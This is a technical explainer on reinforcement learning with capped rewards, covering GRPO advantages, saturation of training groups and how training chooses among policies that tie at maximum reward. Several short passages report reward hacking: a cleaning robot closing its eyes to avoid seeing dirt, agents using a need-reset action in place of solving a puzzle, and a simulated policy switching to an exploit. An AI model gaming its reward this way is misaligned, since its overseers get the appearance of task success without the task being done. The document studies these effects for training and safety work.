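# What shapes a trained policy's behavior once it reliably earns the maximum reward

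## Capped rewards and the policies that tie at the maximum

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts with a reward function and making high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward often has a maximum. For example, when math answers are graded as right or wrong, or programs are graded on whether they pass their tests, every success gets the same maximum score. Once a system earns the maximum on nearly every attempt, the reward no longer ranks its attempts, even though they may still differ a great deal.

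### Policies, rollouts and advantages

A *policy* is the trained system viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output or action. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a policy that maps a prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses. For a game-playing agent, the policy assigns probabilities to the possible moves at each step until the episode ends. A *rollout* is one complete response or episode sampled from the policy during training. The *reward* is a rollout's numerical score, and training aims to raise the average reward over prompts and the rollouts the policy might produce.

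Policy-gradient methods raise that average in small steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, reduces the many variants to one shape:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, and the gradient term is the direction of change in them that makes output *a* more likely in situation *s*. The factor Ψ is a score for that output. A positive score makes the output more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing.

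The raw reward can serve as Ψ, but it makes the update noisy. If nearly every rollout earns 1, nearly every rollout's term in the update pushes that rollout's probability up, and most of these pushes work against each other because probabilities must sum to one. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of what the policy typically earns in that situation. This reduces the variance of the update. It leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, because the gradient term averages to zero over the policy's own outputs.

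The *advantage* is a rollout's reward minus the baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it exactly as A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action *a* and V is the expected return from the same situation under the policy's usual mix of actions. An action about as good as usual has an advantage near zero, so it should produce only a small update.

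### GRPO on a group of eight answers

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, trains an additional network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which needs no such network. The trainer samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

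Take eight answers to one math problem. A checker gives each answer 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Say six are right. The mean reward is 0.75, so each right answer sits 0.25 above the mean and each wrong one 0.75 below it. GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, a step known as *standardization*. For right-or-wrong rewards Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write that standard deviation as √(k(G−k))/G, with k right answers in a group of G. Here it is √12/8, or about 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. In general, if the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, answer *i* with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

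$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives that answer's advantage. For token *t* of answer *i*, the trainer then computes

$$\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

It averages this quantity over each answer's tokens, which means dividing by the answer's length, then averages over the answers in the group and adjusts the parameters to increase the result.

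The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the group. It starts at 1. Once ρ has moved more than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favors, clipping removes the incentive to push it further, which limits how much a single batch can change the policy. The last term is a *KL penalty* for departing from a reference policy, and β is its weight. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and set β to 0.04. Many later reasoning models were trained with β set to zero.

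Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling. Leaving aside the KL penalty and the division by answer length, Bay and Yearick prove that the reward part of this update equals the standard deviation of the rewards times a difference: the average direction that makes the right answers more likely, minus the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. The update compares right answers with wrong ones, so all six right answers get the same +0.58, whether their reasoning was tidy, rambling or lucky.

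If all eight answers are right, the mean is 1 and every difference from it is 0, so every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, which would make the formula 0/0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) find in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that such a group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The same holds for eight wrong answers. A group whose rewards are all equal is a *unanimous group*, and one with at least one success and one failure is a *mixed group*. *Saturation* is the state in which nearly every rollout on a training prompt earns the maximum, so that nearly every group is unanimous.

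Three more quantities matter once the rewards agree.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are: H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), summed over the possible outputs y. It is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when every output is equally likely.

*KL divergence* measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y sampled from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on outputs that are rare under π_ref.

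The *reference policy* π_ref is the frozen model in that comparison, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Some procedures replace it with the latest policy from time to time.

### Why put a cap on a reward

A *capped reward* cannot exceed a fixed maximum. One common form is a binary reward, which gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Another is min(r, c), which rises with an open-ended score r until it reaches the cap c. Both are flat above the cap, but they differ below it. With c = 10, an agent that collects nine coins earns 9 under min(r, c) and 0 under a binary reward for collecting ten.

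That flat region requires a maximum that many different rollouts can reach, and an upper bound on the reward does not guarantee one. MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world tasks for testing agents, gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T for success at step t, where T is the time limit. This reward never exceeds 1, but a faster solution always earns more than a slower one.

Capping an agent's reward can limit its ambition. Without a cap, every coin adds the same reward, so a scheme with a 1% chance of a million coins is worth 10,000 coins on average, far more than a safe ten. If the reward is capped at ten coins, the same scheme is worth 0.1. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of ways that trained systems can go wrong, argues that caps can rule out strategies with a low probability of an enormous reward. It also notes that a cap doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes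 to avoid seeing dirt, since doing so earns the maximum as well. And the cap may have to apply to the total reward rather than to each time step, because an agent that can earn at most one coin per step still gains from every extra step.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which also treats a large negative reward as possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes wary of unfamiliar schemes because it could gain little from them and might lose a great deal. A safe mentor takes over whenever the predicted value drops below a threshold. The paper proves safety and performance guarantees for this design, but the proofs concern an agent that weighs outcomes by Bayesian probabilities. The agent is wary because it treats a large loss as possible, and capping rewards under policy-gradient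 training does not by itself produce this wariness.

There is also evidence that limiting what an exploit can earn does not protect the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained PPO agents on a MiniGrid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. On top of the task reward, agents earned a reward for relieving three artificial needs, equal at each step to the drop in the sum of the squared needs. The needs started at 0.5 each, so the sum started at 0.75. Over an episode, the relief rewards add up to the starting sum minus the final one, so they could not exceed 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agents an easy action that reset their needs to zero. Agents with this action solved the puzzle on 2 of 80 random seeds, compared with 71 of the same 80 without it. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer sampled, some solution earned more than 0.75, but most of these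 agents failed to learn one, and their policies stayed close to random. This counts against trusting a cap to keep training on course, but because the agents failed before reaching the maximum reward, it doesn't show what a policy does after reaching it.

### Ten coins, three policies

An agent earns 1 if it collects at least ten coins in an episode and 0 otherwise. The level holds far more than ten. Consider three policies:

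- The *stopper* collects ten coins and then stands still.
- The *collector* goes on picking up coins until time runs out.
- The *wanderer* collects ten and then walks around without any pattern.

All three policies earn 1 every time. They are *tied policies*, meaning that they earn the same maximal reward in training but may differ in every other way. The cap removes the reward for the eleventh coin but adds no penalty for picking it up, so it doesn't ensure that training produces the intended policy, the stopper, which stops after ten coins.

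If a GRPO group contains three episodes from the stopper, three from the collector and two from the wanderer, all eight rewards are 1 and all eight advantages are 0. Adding a failed episode, one that ends with nine coins, makes the rewards differ, but the successes all receive the same positive advantage whatever the agent did after the tenth coin. The same is true of episodes that earn the maximum when the reward is min(coins, 10) instead of binary.

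Far more than three policies tie. Huang and colleagues define the set of optimal responses for each prompt as those that earn the highest available reward. Any policy that puts all of its probability inside this set earns the maximum, however it divides that probability. A policy that follows the stopper on 70% of episodes and the collector on 30% ties with both, and so does every other split. With thousands of optimal rollouts, the tied policies form a large continuous region where expected reward is constant.

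This kind of tie is exact only while success is certain. Suppose the counter that decides the reward misses each coin 1% of the time. An agent that stops at ten coins by its own count then succeeds on about 90% of episodes (0.99 to the tenth power), while the collector, which picks up extra coins, almost never fails. Groups again contain both successes and failures, and training favors extra coins. Anyone who sees an agent hoarding under a capped reward should therefore first check whether the policies really tied.

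Language models can also earn the maximum reward in different ways. A short proof, a long one with three rounds of checking, and a muddled argument that reaches the correct number all earn 1 from a checker that grades only the final answer. In practice, all of a model's rollouts on a prompt often earn the same reward. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to call software tools and found that only about 20% of prompts produced any difference in reward between rollouts. On the rest, either every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed. When a model solved a prompt on every rollout, it usually did so again on the next pass through the data. For most of training, the chance of this was above 80% for single-turn tasks and above 90% for multi-turn tasks.

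Tied policies can also behave differently in situations that training doesn't cover. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, model a language model as a weighted mix of component policies and point out that the components with the highest training reward may behave very differently, and perhaps much worse, on other tasks. For example, if the coin agent is moved to a level where the remaining coins lie across a busy road, the stopper stays on the pavement and the collector walks into traffic, even though both earned the same reward in every training episode.

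Several things might determine which of the tied policies training produces. The policy may keep doing whatever it was doing when the rewards stopped differing, which depends on the model it started from and the route training took. An entropy bonus, an added term that favors more random outputs, might favor a policy that wanders, while a KL penalty could pull the policy back toward the behavior of its reference policy. A small secondary reward, for finishing early or writing briefly, might decide the outcome once the main reward is equal everywhere. The policy might also *drift*, changing for reasons other than reward differences on these prompts, such as random noise or training on other tasks that share the same parameters. Or the model and its training method may have an *inductive bias*, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally. It is also possible that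 nothing systematic decides and the outcome varies with the random seed. If training does produce a policy that stops, it would still be unclear whether that policy is *satisficing*, in the rough sense of settling for what is good enough, or has merely ended up standing still.

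## How the learning signal fades near the maximum

These influences matter little while rollouts on the same prompt still earn different rewards, because those differences then account for most of the update. The differences become rare as the policy improves, but they seldom disappear completely, and the few that remain can keep changing a policy that already succeeds almost every time.

### Fewer and fewer mixed groups

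A group whose rollouts all earn the maximum has only zero advantages, with or without standardization, whatever the group size or the cap.

How often it happens depends on p, the policy's success rate on the prompt. Rollouts on one prompt are independent samples, so all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G:

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Near the maximum the second term is negligible. The remaining groups are mixed, and their share drops quickly:

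| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Larger groups only delay the problem. At p = 0.99, a group needs 69 samples to have an even chance of including a failure, and at p = 0.999 it needs 693. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a dataset's average success rate can be misleading. A policy that always solves nine prompts in ten and never solves the tenth averages 90% but produces no mixed groups.

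A mixed group still produces a strong update when one appears. Bay and Yearick proved that the update's weight is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G−k))/G for k successes in a group of G. In a group of eight, this weight is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for seven successes and one failure, and 0 for eight successes. The seven-to-one group has a mean reward of 0.875, so the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38.

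*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as accuracy rises during training, most advantages cluster near zero, while a shrinking number of failures have large negative ones. In the advantage formula, the penalty on a failure grows without limit as the group's success rate approaches 1. But a mixed group of G rollouts contains at least one failure, so the penalty never exceeds √(G−1).

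Standardized GRPO therefore loses its signal mainly because mixed groups become rare. At p = 0.999, about one in 125 groups of eight is mixed, and the weight of such a group is still at least 66% of the largest possible weight.

Without standardization, the advantages in the remaining mixed groups are also consistently too high. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the group's mean with the policy's true success rate, p. At p = 0.99, a failure's true advantage is −0.99, but the lone failure in a group of eight gets only −0.875. Each success gets +0.125 when its true advantage is +0.01. Whenever p exceeds (G−1)/G, the advantages in every mixed group are too high, because the group's mean can't be higher than (G−1)/G. The errors cancel on average once the unanimous groups, whose advantages are all zero, are included.

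### How fast the failure rate falls

Consider a policy with a single parameter, the *logit* θ, which sets its success rate on one prompt:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

The success rate p approaches 1 as θ grows, but does not reach 1 at any finite θ. Raising θ by a small amount lowers the failure rate, q = 1 − p, by pq times that amount.

Start with the version that doesn't standardize. A group with k successes pushes θ up in proportion to k(G−k)/G², which is the variance of the group's rewards. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the average of this variance as p(1−p)(G−1)/G. Multiplying that average push by its effect on q, with learning rate η and t counting updates, gives

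$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{G-1}{G}\,p^2q^2 \;\approx\; -\eta\,\frac{G-1}{G}\,q^2 \quad\text{for small } q$$

This equation makes 1/q grow at a constant rate, so the failure rate falls roughly as 1/t:

$$q(t) \approx \frac{G}{\eta\,(G-1)\,t}$$

One factor of q arises because failures are rare, so few groups contain both successes and failures. The other arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top, so the same change in θ changes the success rate less and less as it nears the maximum.

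With standardization, the push from each group is √(k(G−k))/G. Bay and Yearick show that in very large groups its average approaches √(pq). The failure rate then shrinks at a speed proportional to q^(3/2), which makes it fall as 1/t², faster than before. This faster phase ends when q nears 1/G. Below that point nearly every mixed group has exactly one failure. Such groups occur with probability of about Gq and carry a weight of √(G−1)/G, so the average push is about √(G−1)·q. That gives

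$$\frac{dq}{dt} \approx -\eta\sqrt{G-1}\;q^2, \qquad q(t) \approx \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{G-1}\;t}$$

The failure rate again falls on the order of 1/t. With groups of eight (G = 8), the faster phase ends by the time the policy succeeds on about 88% of attempts. After that, standardization only multiplies the speed by G/√(G−1), or about 3. At a learning rate of 1, reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about 340 updates with standardization and 1,030 without it. Reducing it further to 0.01% takes about ten times as many updates in both cases.

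Bay and Yearick also simulated this kind of training. They gave each of 6,000 prompts its own logit, took the starting difficulties from a real math dataset, and ran 150 steps with groups of eight. The share of unanimous groups rose toward one and followed the formula almost exactly (R² = 0.999). GRPO reached an average success rate of 0.99 on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips standardization.

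Real language models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one problem can remove failures on another. Neither the derivation nor the simulation includes this effect, or optimizer momentum, which keeps applying earlier updates for a while. The 1/t rate best describes a prompt that doesn't benefit from training on the others.

### Almost flat and exactly flat

So a policy trained this way approaches the maximum reward but seldom reaches it. Near the maximum, a more reliable policy still earns slightly more on average, and each rare failure still pushes training toward reliability. But policies with equal success rates earn the same average reward. The stopper and the collector from the coin example both earn 1 every time, so more episodes will never produce a reward difference between them.

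Both descriptions can fit the same model. Suppose a language model fails on one rollout in 1,000 and succeeds on the other 999 with a mix of short and long proofs. Making the failures rarer would raise its expected reward slightly, but shifting probability from short proofs to long ones wouldn't change it.

Sampling can also reduce the learning signal to exactly zero before the policy is perfect. Some training setups sample only from a model's most likely tokens, so a failure that begins with an unlikely token never appears in training. It may still appear later if users sample without that restriction.

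Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested how much learning signal is left in problems that look solved. They used ordinary GRPO to train two small models on only those problems from MATH, a standard set of competition-style questions, that the starting model had answered correctly eight times out of eight. Average scores over eight benchmarks rose from 28.2 to 28.9 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score rose from 13 to 27 on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics contest, but fell from 39 to 31 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

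Some of the "solved" problems were probably still producing failures, which may explain those gains. Eight successes in eight attempts don't establish a success rate of 1. If the policy solves a problem with probability 0.9, all eight attempts succeed 43% of the time, and in training a group of attempts at that problem still contains both successes and failures 57% of the time.

*Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "saturated" more loosely, to describe the whole MATH training set. Its 4-billion-parameter model started with 82.5% accuracy on MATH, and GRPO raised this to 86.4%, so many prompts still provided a learning signal. The paper argues that vanishing advantages drive a policy to collapse onto a few familiar solution patterns, but a zero advantage doesn't change the policy's probabilities. If the policy narrows, the cause must be something that still produces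 updates, such as the remaining mixed groups.

### What a learned baseline does in PPO

PPO subtracts a trained value network's prediction from the reward, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. As the policy gets closer to succeeding every time, the network learns to predict rewards close to 1, and the advantages of successful rollouts shrink toward 0 but may not reach it. If the network predicts 0.97, a success gets an advantage of +0.03 even when every other rollout in the batch also succeeds.

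Part of that remainder can be useful. As Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, GRPO's mean estimates only the value of the starting prompt, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. PPO's network makes a new prediction at each step. Suppose the coin agent steps onto a ledge and the network, trained on earlier falls, lowers its prediction from 0.99 to 0.9. In the simplest version, which scores each step by the change in predicted value, that step gets a negative advantage even if every episode in the batch earns 1. PPO can therefore keep learning from failures that are no longer in the batch, but GRPO can't.

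This doesn't break the tie among the stopper, the collector and the wanderer. After the tenth coin, the correct prediction is 1 whatever the agent does next, so any remaining advantage is prediction error. Such errors can still move the policy, but not toward a higher reward.

### Other reasons for a missing gradient

A group of eight failures provides no learning signal, just like a group of eight successes, but in this case the policy has found nothing worth reinforcing. Aphale and Liu calculate that, with groups of eight, most groups are all wrong once the success rate falls below 8.3%. By symmetry, most are all correct once it rises above 91.7%. After long supervised training, one of their coding models dropped from a success rate of 8.5% to 2.0% between steps 50 and 200 of GRPO. By step 200, nearly all of its groups were unanimous even though it was far from the maximum reward.

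In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), Verma recommends logging the share of all-right groups separately from the share of all-wrong groups, and describes a run that shows why. On a model with 32 billion parameters, 70% of training steps showed zero reward and zero loss, and Verma almost stopped the run. The groups in those steps were all wrong, but the model was learning steadily from the mixed groups in other steps. The loss is also a poor guide, because a KL penalty or another added term can keep it changing after the reward part has gone to zero.

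The problem is older than GRPO. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2024), Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever its rewards have a small standard deviation, even if the average reward is far below the maximum:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\operatorname{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

V is the expected reward on prompt x, L is the output length, and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Three of seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts for which nearly all of the pretrained model's outputs earned about the same low reward. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts much less than on others.

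A similar result has been proved for PPO. The Adam optimizer didn't fix the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with small reward variance still contributed little compared with the rest. A short phase of supervised training did help, in some cases on as few as 1% of the prompts. Saturation, where the policy already earns the maximum reward, is the only case of small reward variance in which the policy can't earn more.

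In deep learning, "vanishing gradients" more often means that an error signal shrinks as it passes backward through many layers. Under saturation, the gradient vanishes because the reward comparison produces no signal, even if the network transmits signals well. Supervised training can still produce a large gradient in the same network on the same prompts.

### How often groups agree in practice

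*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. Of the 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.77%) produced groups with no variance in reward, so only the KL penalty still acted on the policy in those steps. Their share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training.

That figure combines all-correct and all-wrong groups, so it doesn't measure saturation. A large part of the total may be problems the model never solved, though the rise would also be consistent with the model mastering more problems.

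Across model sizes, He and colleagues found that 28–45% of groups had zero advantages. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in math, 24.8% of groups contained only wrong answers and 15.2% only correct ones, so saturation explained about 38% of the lost groups. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, likewise found that more than 35% of prompts produced only wrong answers in runs with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

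Bay and Yearick used recorded attempts from the Big-Math dataset, which lists how often Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed model, solved each of 215,608 problems in 64 attempts. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the groups would be all correct or all wrong. The model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none, so no group size up to 64 would have given a mix of successes and failures on those problems.

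These are mostly small models on fairly hard math, so their high rates of zero advantage are weak evidence of mastery. Saturation is more likely when a task is easy and the trainer keeps reusing a few prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes such a case, in which the trainer rewarded a model for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Under the safety instructions used in training, eight refusals of the same harmful request could easily all earn a reward of 1.

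GRPO showed no learning when the training set had only 30 prompts, so that each came up about 80 times, but it did learn after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suggest that the small set's prompts had saturated one by one until only a few still gave a signal. That is plausible, but saturation remains a guess because they didn't report the share of zero-advantage groups.

### Filtering out solved prompts

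Many trainers remove prompts that no longer produce a comparison, and some do this before training starts. Aphale and Liu ran 16 attempts on each candidate problem and kept only those that their test model solved between 1 and 14 times, which left about 1,100 problems for each of their two models. Screening in advance saves computation during training, but the results go out of date as the policy improves.

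Others filter during training. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards every unanimous group and samples more prompts until the batch contains only mixed ones. When He and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on MATH from 65.0% to 68.3% but required 1.8 times as many rollouts. Dropping the unanimous groups without replacing them gave 67.1% with no extra rollouts. Zhang and colleagues object that both approaches still spend compute generating rollouts that the trainer throws away.

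Filtering shifts the slowdown near the maximum from updates to sampling rather than removing it. In the single-logit model, every group that survives the filter pushes θ up by at least 0.33η, so each update cuts the failure rate by a roughly constant fraction. Per update, that is far faster than 1/t. But the trainer needs about 1,000 rollouts to find each of these mixed groups at a failure rate of 0.1%, and about 10,000 at 0.01%. Filtering also discards the zeros that made the errors described by Yang, Chen and colleagues cancel on average.

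Some researchers try to get a learning signal from prompts the policy already solves. After eight successes in eight attempts, Zhang and colleagues estimate the success rate as 0.9, not 1, which gives every success a positive advantage. Yang, Wang and colleagues similarly added three imaginary zeros to each group's rewards. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the smaller model's average score from 28.9 to 30.7 but lowered the larger model's from 38.7 to 35.9. Both methods reinforce the successful answers the policy happened to sample, without any evidence that those answers are better than other successes.

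The best method in the same experiments was to have the model write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group of eight, which raised the average scores to 31.5 and 41.2. This restores the contrast between right and wrong answers, but the trainer has to create the failures, and the correct answers in a group still all get the same advantage.

If the trainer discards a group's rollouts entirely, it removes any KL penalty or entropy bonus computed on them along with the reward signal. The policy's behavior on a solved prompt can then change only through training on other prompts.

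## How the route to the maximum selects among tied policies

While some rollouts still fail, an update that makes failures rarer also changes the relative probabilities of different successful behaviors, even if those behaviors earn the same reward. By the time every rollout in nearly every group succeeds, these probabilities may have shifted far from their initial values. Rewards within those groups no longer differ, so they don't push the probabilities back.

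### Why the more common success gains more

Take a policy that chooses among a few complete responses to one prompt. Each response *i* has a logit θᵢ, and the *softmax* rule turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes each logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The term in brackets is the advantage. The probability in front of it is there because a policy can only reinforce what it samples. Two right answers in a GRPO group get the same advantage, but a kind of right answer that comes up three times as often collects that advantage three times as often.

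For two responses with the same advantage A, subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = A\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

If response 1 starts out more likely and the advantage A is positive, its lead grows. The research group Geodesic, which studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a success equals the failure rate q, or 1 minus the success rate, so the selection slows as failures become rarer and stops if they disappear.

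Suppose there are three responses with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so the first pushes on the logits are +0.15, +0.10 and −0.25. Both good responses gain, but the first gains more. Following the equations further gives these values, with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates:

| Failure rate | Time | Ratio of the two good responses | First response's share of successes |
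|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 9 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 1% | 66 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 560 | 13 | 93% |
| 0.01% | 5,200 | 38 | 97% |

Most of the shift in shares happens early. The first response's share of successes rises from 60% to 83% in little more than 1% of the time it takes to reduce failures to 0.01%. After that, the ratio is roughly 0.37/√q, so failures must drop a hundredfold for the ratio to grow tenfold.

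With right-or-wrong rewards, the average GRPO update to the three logits points in the same direction whether or not the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With small steps, the policy therefore passes through the same probabilities either way, but gets through them faster with standardization.

### A difference that stays constant

Barzdukas and colleagues proved a general version for their model of a policy as a weighted mix of component policies. The components themselves never change. Training adjusts only their weights, which come from a softmax over logits. If the components' average rewards are not all equal, continuous gradient ascent has two effects:

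- The weight of every component that earns less than the best reward falls toward zero.
- If two components both earn the best reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller strictly increases.

The first effect follows from earlier work on softmax policies. The second, which they call amplification, appears to be new.

Their proof replaces each logit with vᵢ = exp(−θᵢ). If Z is the sum of exp(θⱼ) over all the responses, then pᵢ = 1/(vᵢZ), and

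$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -v_i\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r) = -\frac{r_i-\bar r}{Z}$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on vᵢ. Two responses with the same reward therefore have values of v that fall at the same speed, and the difference between them, exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂), stays constant. Write c for v₂ − v₁, which is positive if response 1 starts out likelier. Then

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{v_2}{v_1} = 1 + \frac{c}{v_1}$$

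As long as worse responses have some probability, the best responses have a positive advantage, so v₁ keeps falling and the ratio keeps rising. In the example, setting each logit to the logarithm of its starting probability gives v₁ = 3.33, v₂ = 5 and c = 1.67. When failures fall to 1%, v₁ has dropped to 0.44, and the ratio is 1 + 1.67/0.44, or about 4.8.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leading component ends up with all of the weight. In their model it does. The pushes pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) always add up to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant. The logits of the worse components fall without limit, so the logits of the best ones must, in total, rise without limit, and v must approach zero for at least one of them. The differences between the best components' values of v are fixed, so only the smallest can approach zero, and it belongs to the component that started with the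 most weight. If several components started tied for the most weight, they end up sharing all of it equally.

This takes a very long time. When the failure rate falls as 1/t, the ratio grows only as the square root of t, so a real run would end with the policy still using some of the other good responses.

### The tied options have to compete with failure

Amplification occurs only when the equally good options share a softmax with something worse. After the tenth coin, all actions of the coin agent from earlier have the same advantage, even when GRPO scores them along with the rest of a successful episode. An equal push on every action cancels out on average.

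If the agent chose between stopping and collecting only after the tenth coin, with separate parameters for that situation, amplification wouldn't favor either. It could favor one if the policy effectively commits to stopping or collecting earlier. Suppose the agent starts each episode as a stopper, a collector or a clumsy explorer that usually fails. Training then makes the first two more common at the expense of the third, and whichever of the two was more common to begin with gains more. A network that uses the same parameters throughout an episode falls between these cases, because habits that help it find the first ten coins may carry over to what it does afterwards.

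Language models probably have to choose before success is guaranteed more often than after. For example, a model picks its approach to a proof before it is certain that the proof will work, so it is choosing between good and bad methods from the first line.

### Chance in the first few groups

The equations describe average updates, but a trainer estimates each update from samples. Geodesic ran twenty simulations of a three-response policy from the same starting point, with equal probabilities on the two good responses. The average update would have kept those probabilities equal, but with finite samples the runs ended with very different mixtures, some dominated by one good response and some by the other.

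Small chance differences in sampling can break the symmetry. If two good responses each have a probability of 25%, the first group of eight contains unequal numbers of them about 80% of the time. The more frequent response is reinforced more, which makes it likelier to be the more frequent one in the next group too. Larger batches and a lower learning rate narrowed the spread in the simulations because they bring each update closer to the average. So when the starting odds are close, the random seed may determine which tied policy wins, and the batch size affects how strongly the seed influences the outcome.

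Starting odds matter much less when the options aren't tied. In another of Geodesic's simulations, an honest method solved 80% of tasks and an exploit earned the reward every time. If the exploit started out rare enough, the policy first learned the honest method, but with more updates it switched to the exploit, as the theorem implies it eventually must. Small samples made even the early phase unreliable, because a few lucky draws of the exploit could increase its probability from the start.

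Geodesic notes that none of this proves that large language models behave the same way. It proposes testing this directly by planting a harmless habit in a model at different frequencies before reinforcement learning and measuring how common the habit is afterwards. The language-model experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues only partly fill this gap, because most of them set one rewarded policy against others that earned less. In one experiment, though, two policies were both designed to answer the training questions correctly, and their examples had made up 15% and 5% of the model's earlier training data. After reinforcement learning, the model used the more common of the two 81% of the time. That fits amplification, but this policy was already more common before reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't by itself show that its lead grew.

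### Updates that keep the starting odds

The lead of the more common success depends on how the algorithm measures the size of a step. Ordinary gradient ascent measures it by the change in the parameters. *Natural policy gradient* measures it by the change in the policy's output probabilities. For a softmax policy this cancels the probability in front of the advantage, and what remains is

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = r_1 - r_2$$

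Biologists know the first equation as the replicator equation, which describes how types with different fitness spread through a population. When two rewards are equal, the right-hand side of the second equation is zero, so the ratio of the two good responses in the example stays at 1.5 throughout. Their probabilities approach 0.6 and 0.4 while failures disappear exponentially fast. The final policy is different from before, although the objective, the rewards and the starting point are the same.

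Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to tasks with many steps. They consider a policy with separate probabilities for each state, where every action starts with some probability and the agent can reach every state. Natural policy gradient in continuous time then converges to

$$\pi_\infty = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi^*}\ \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

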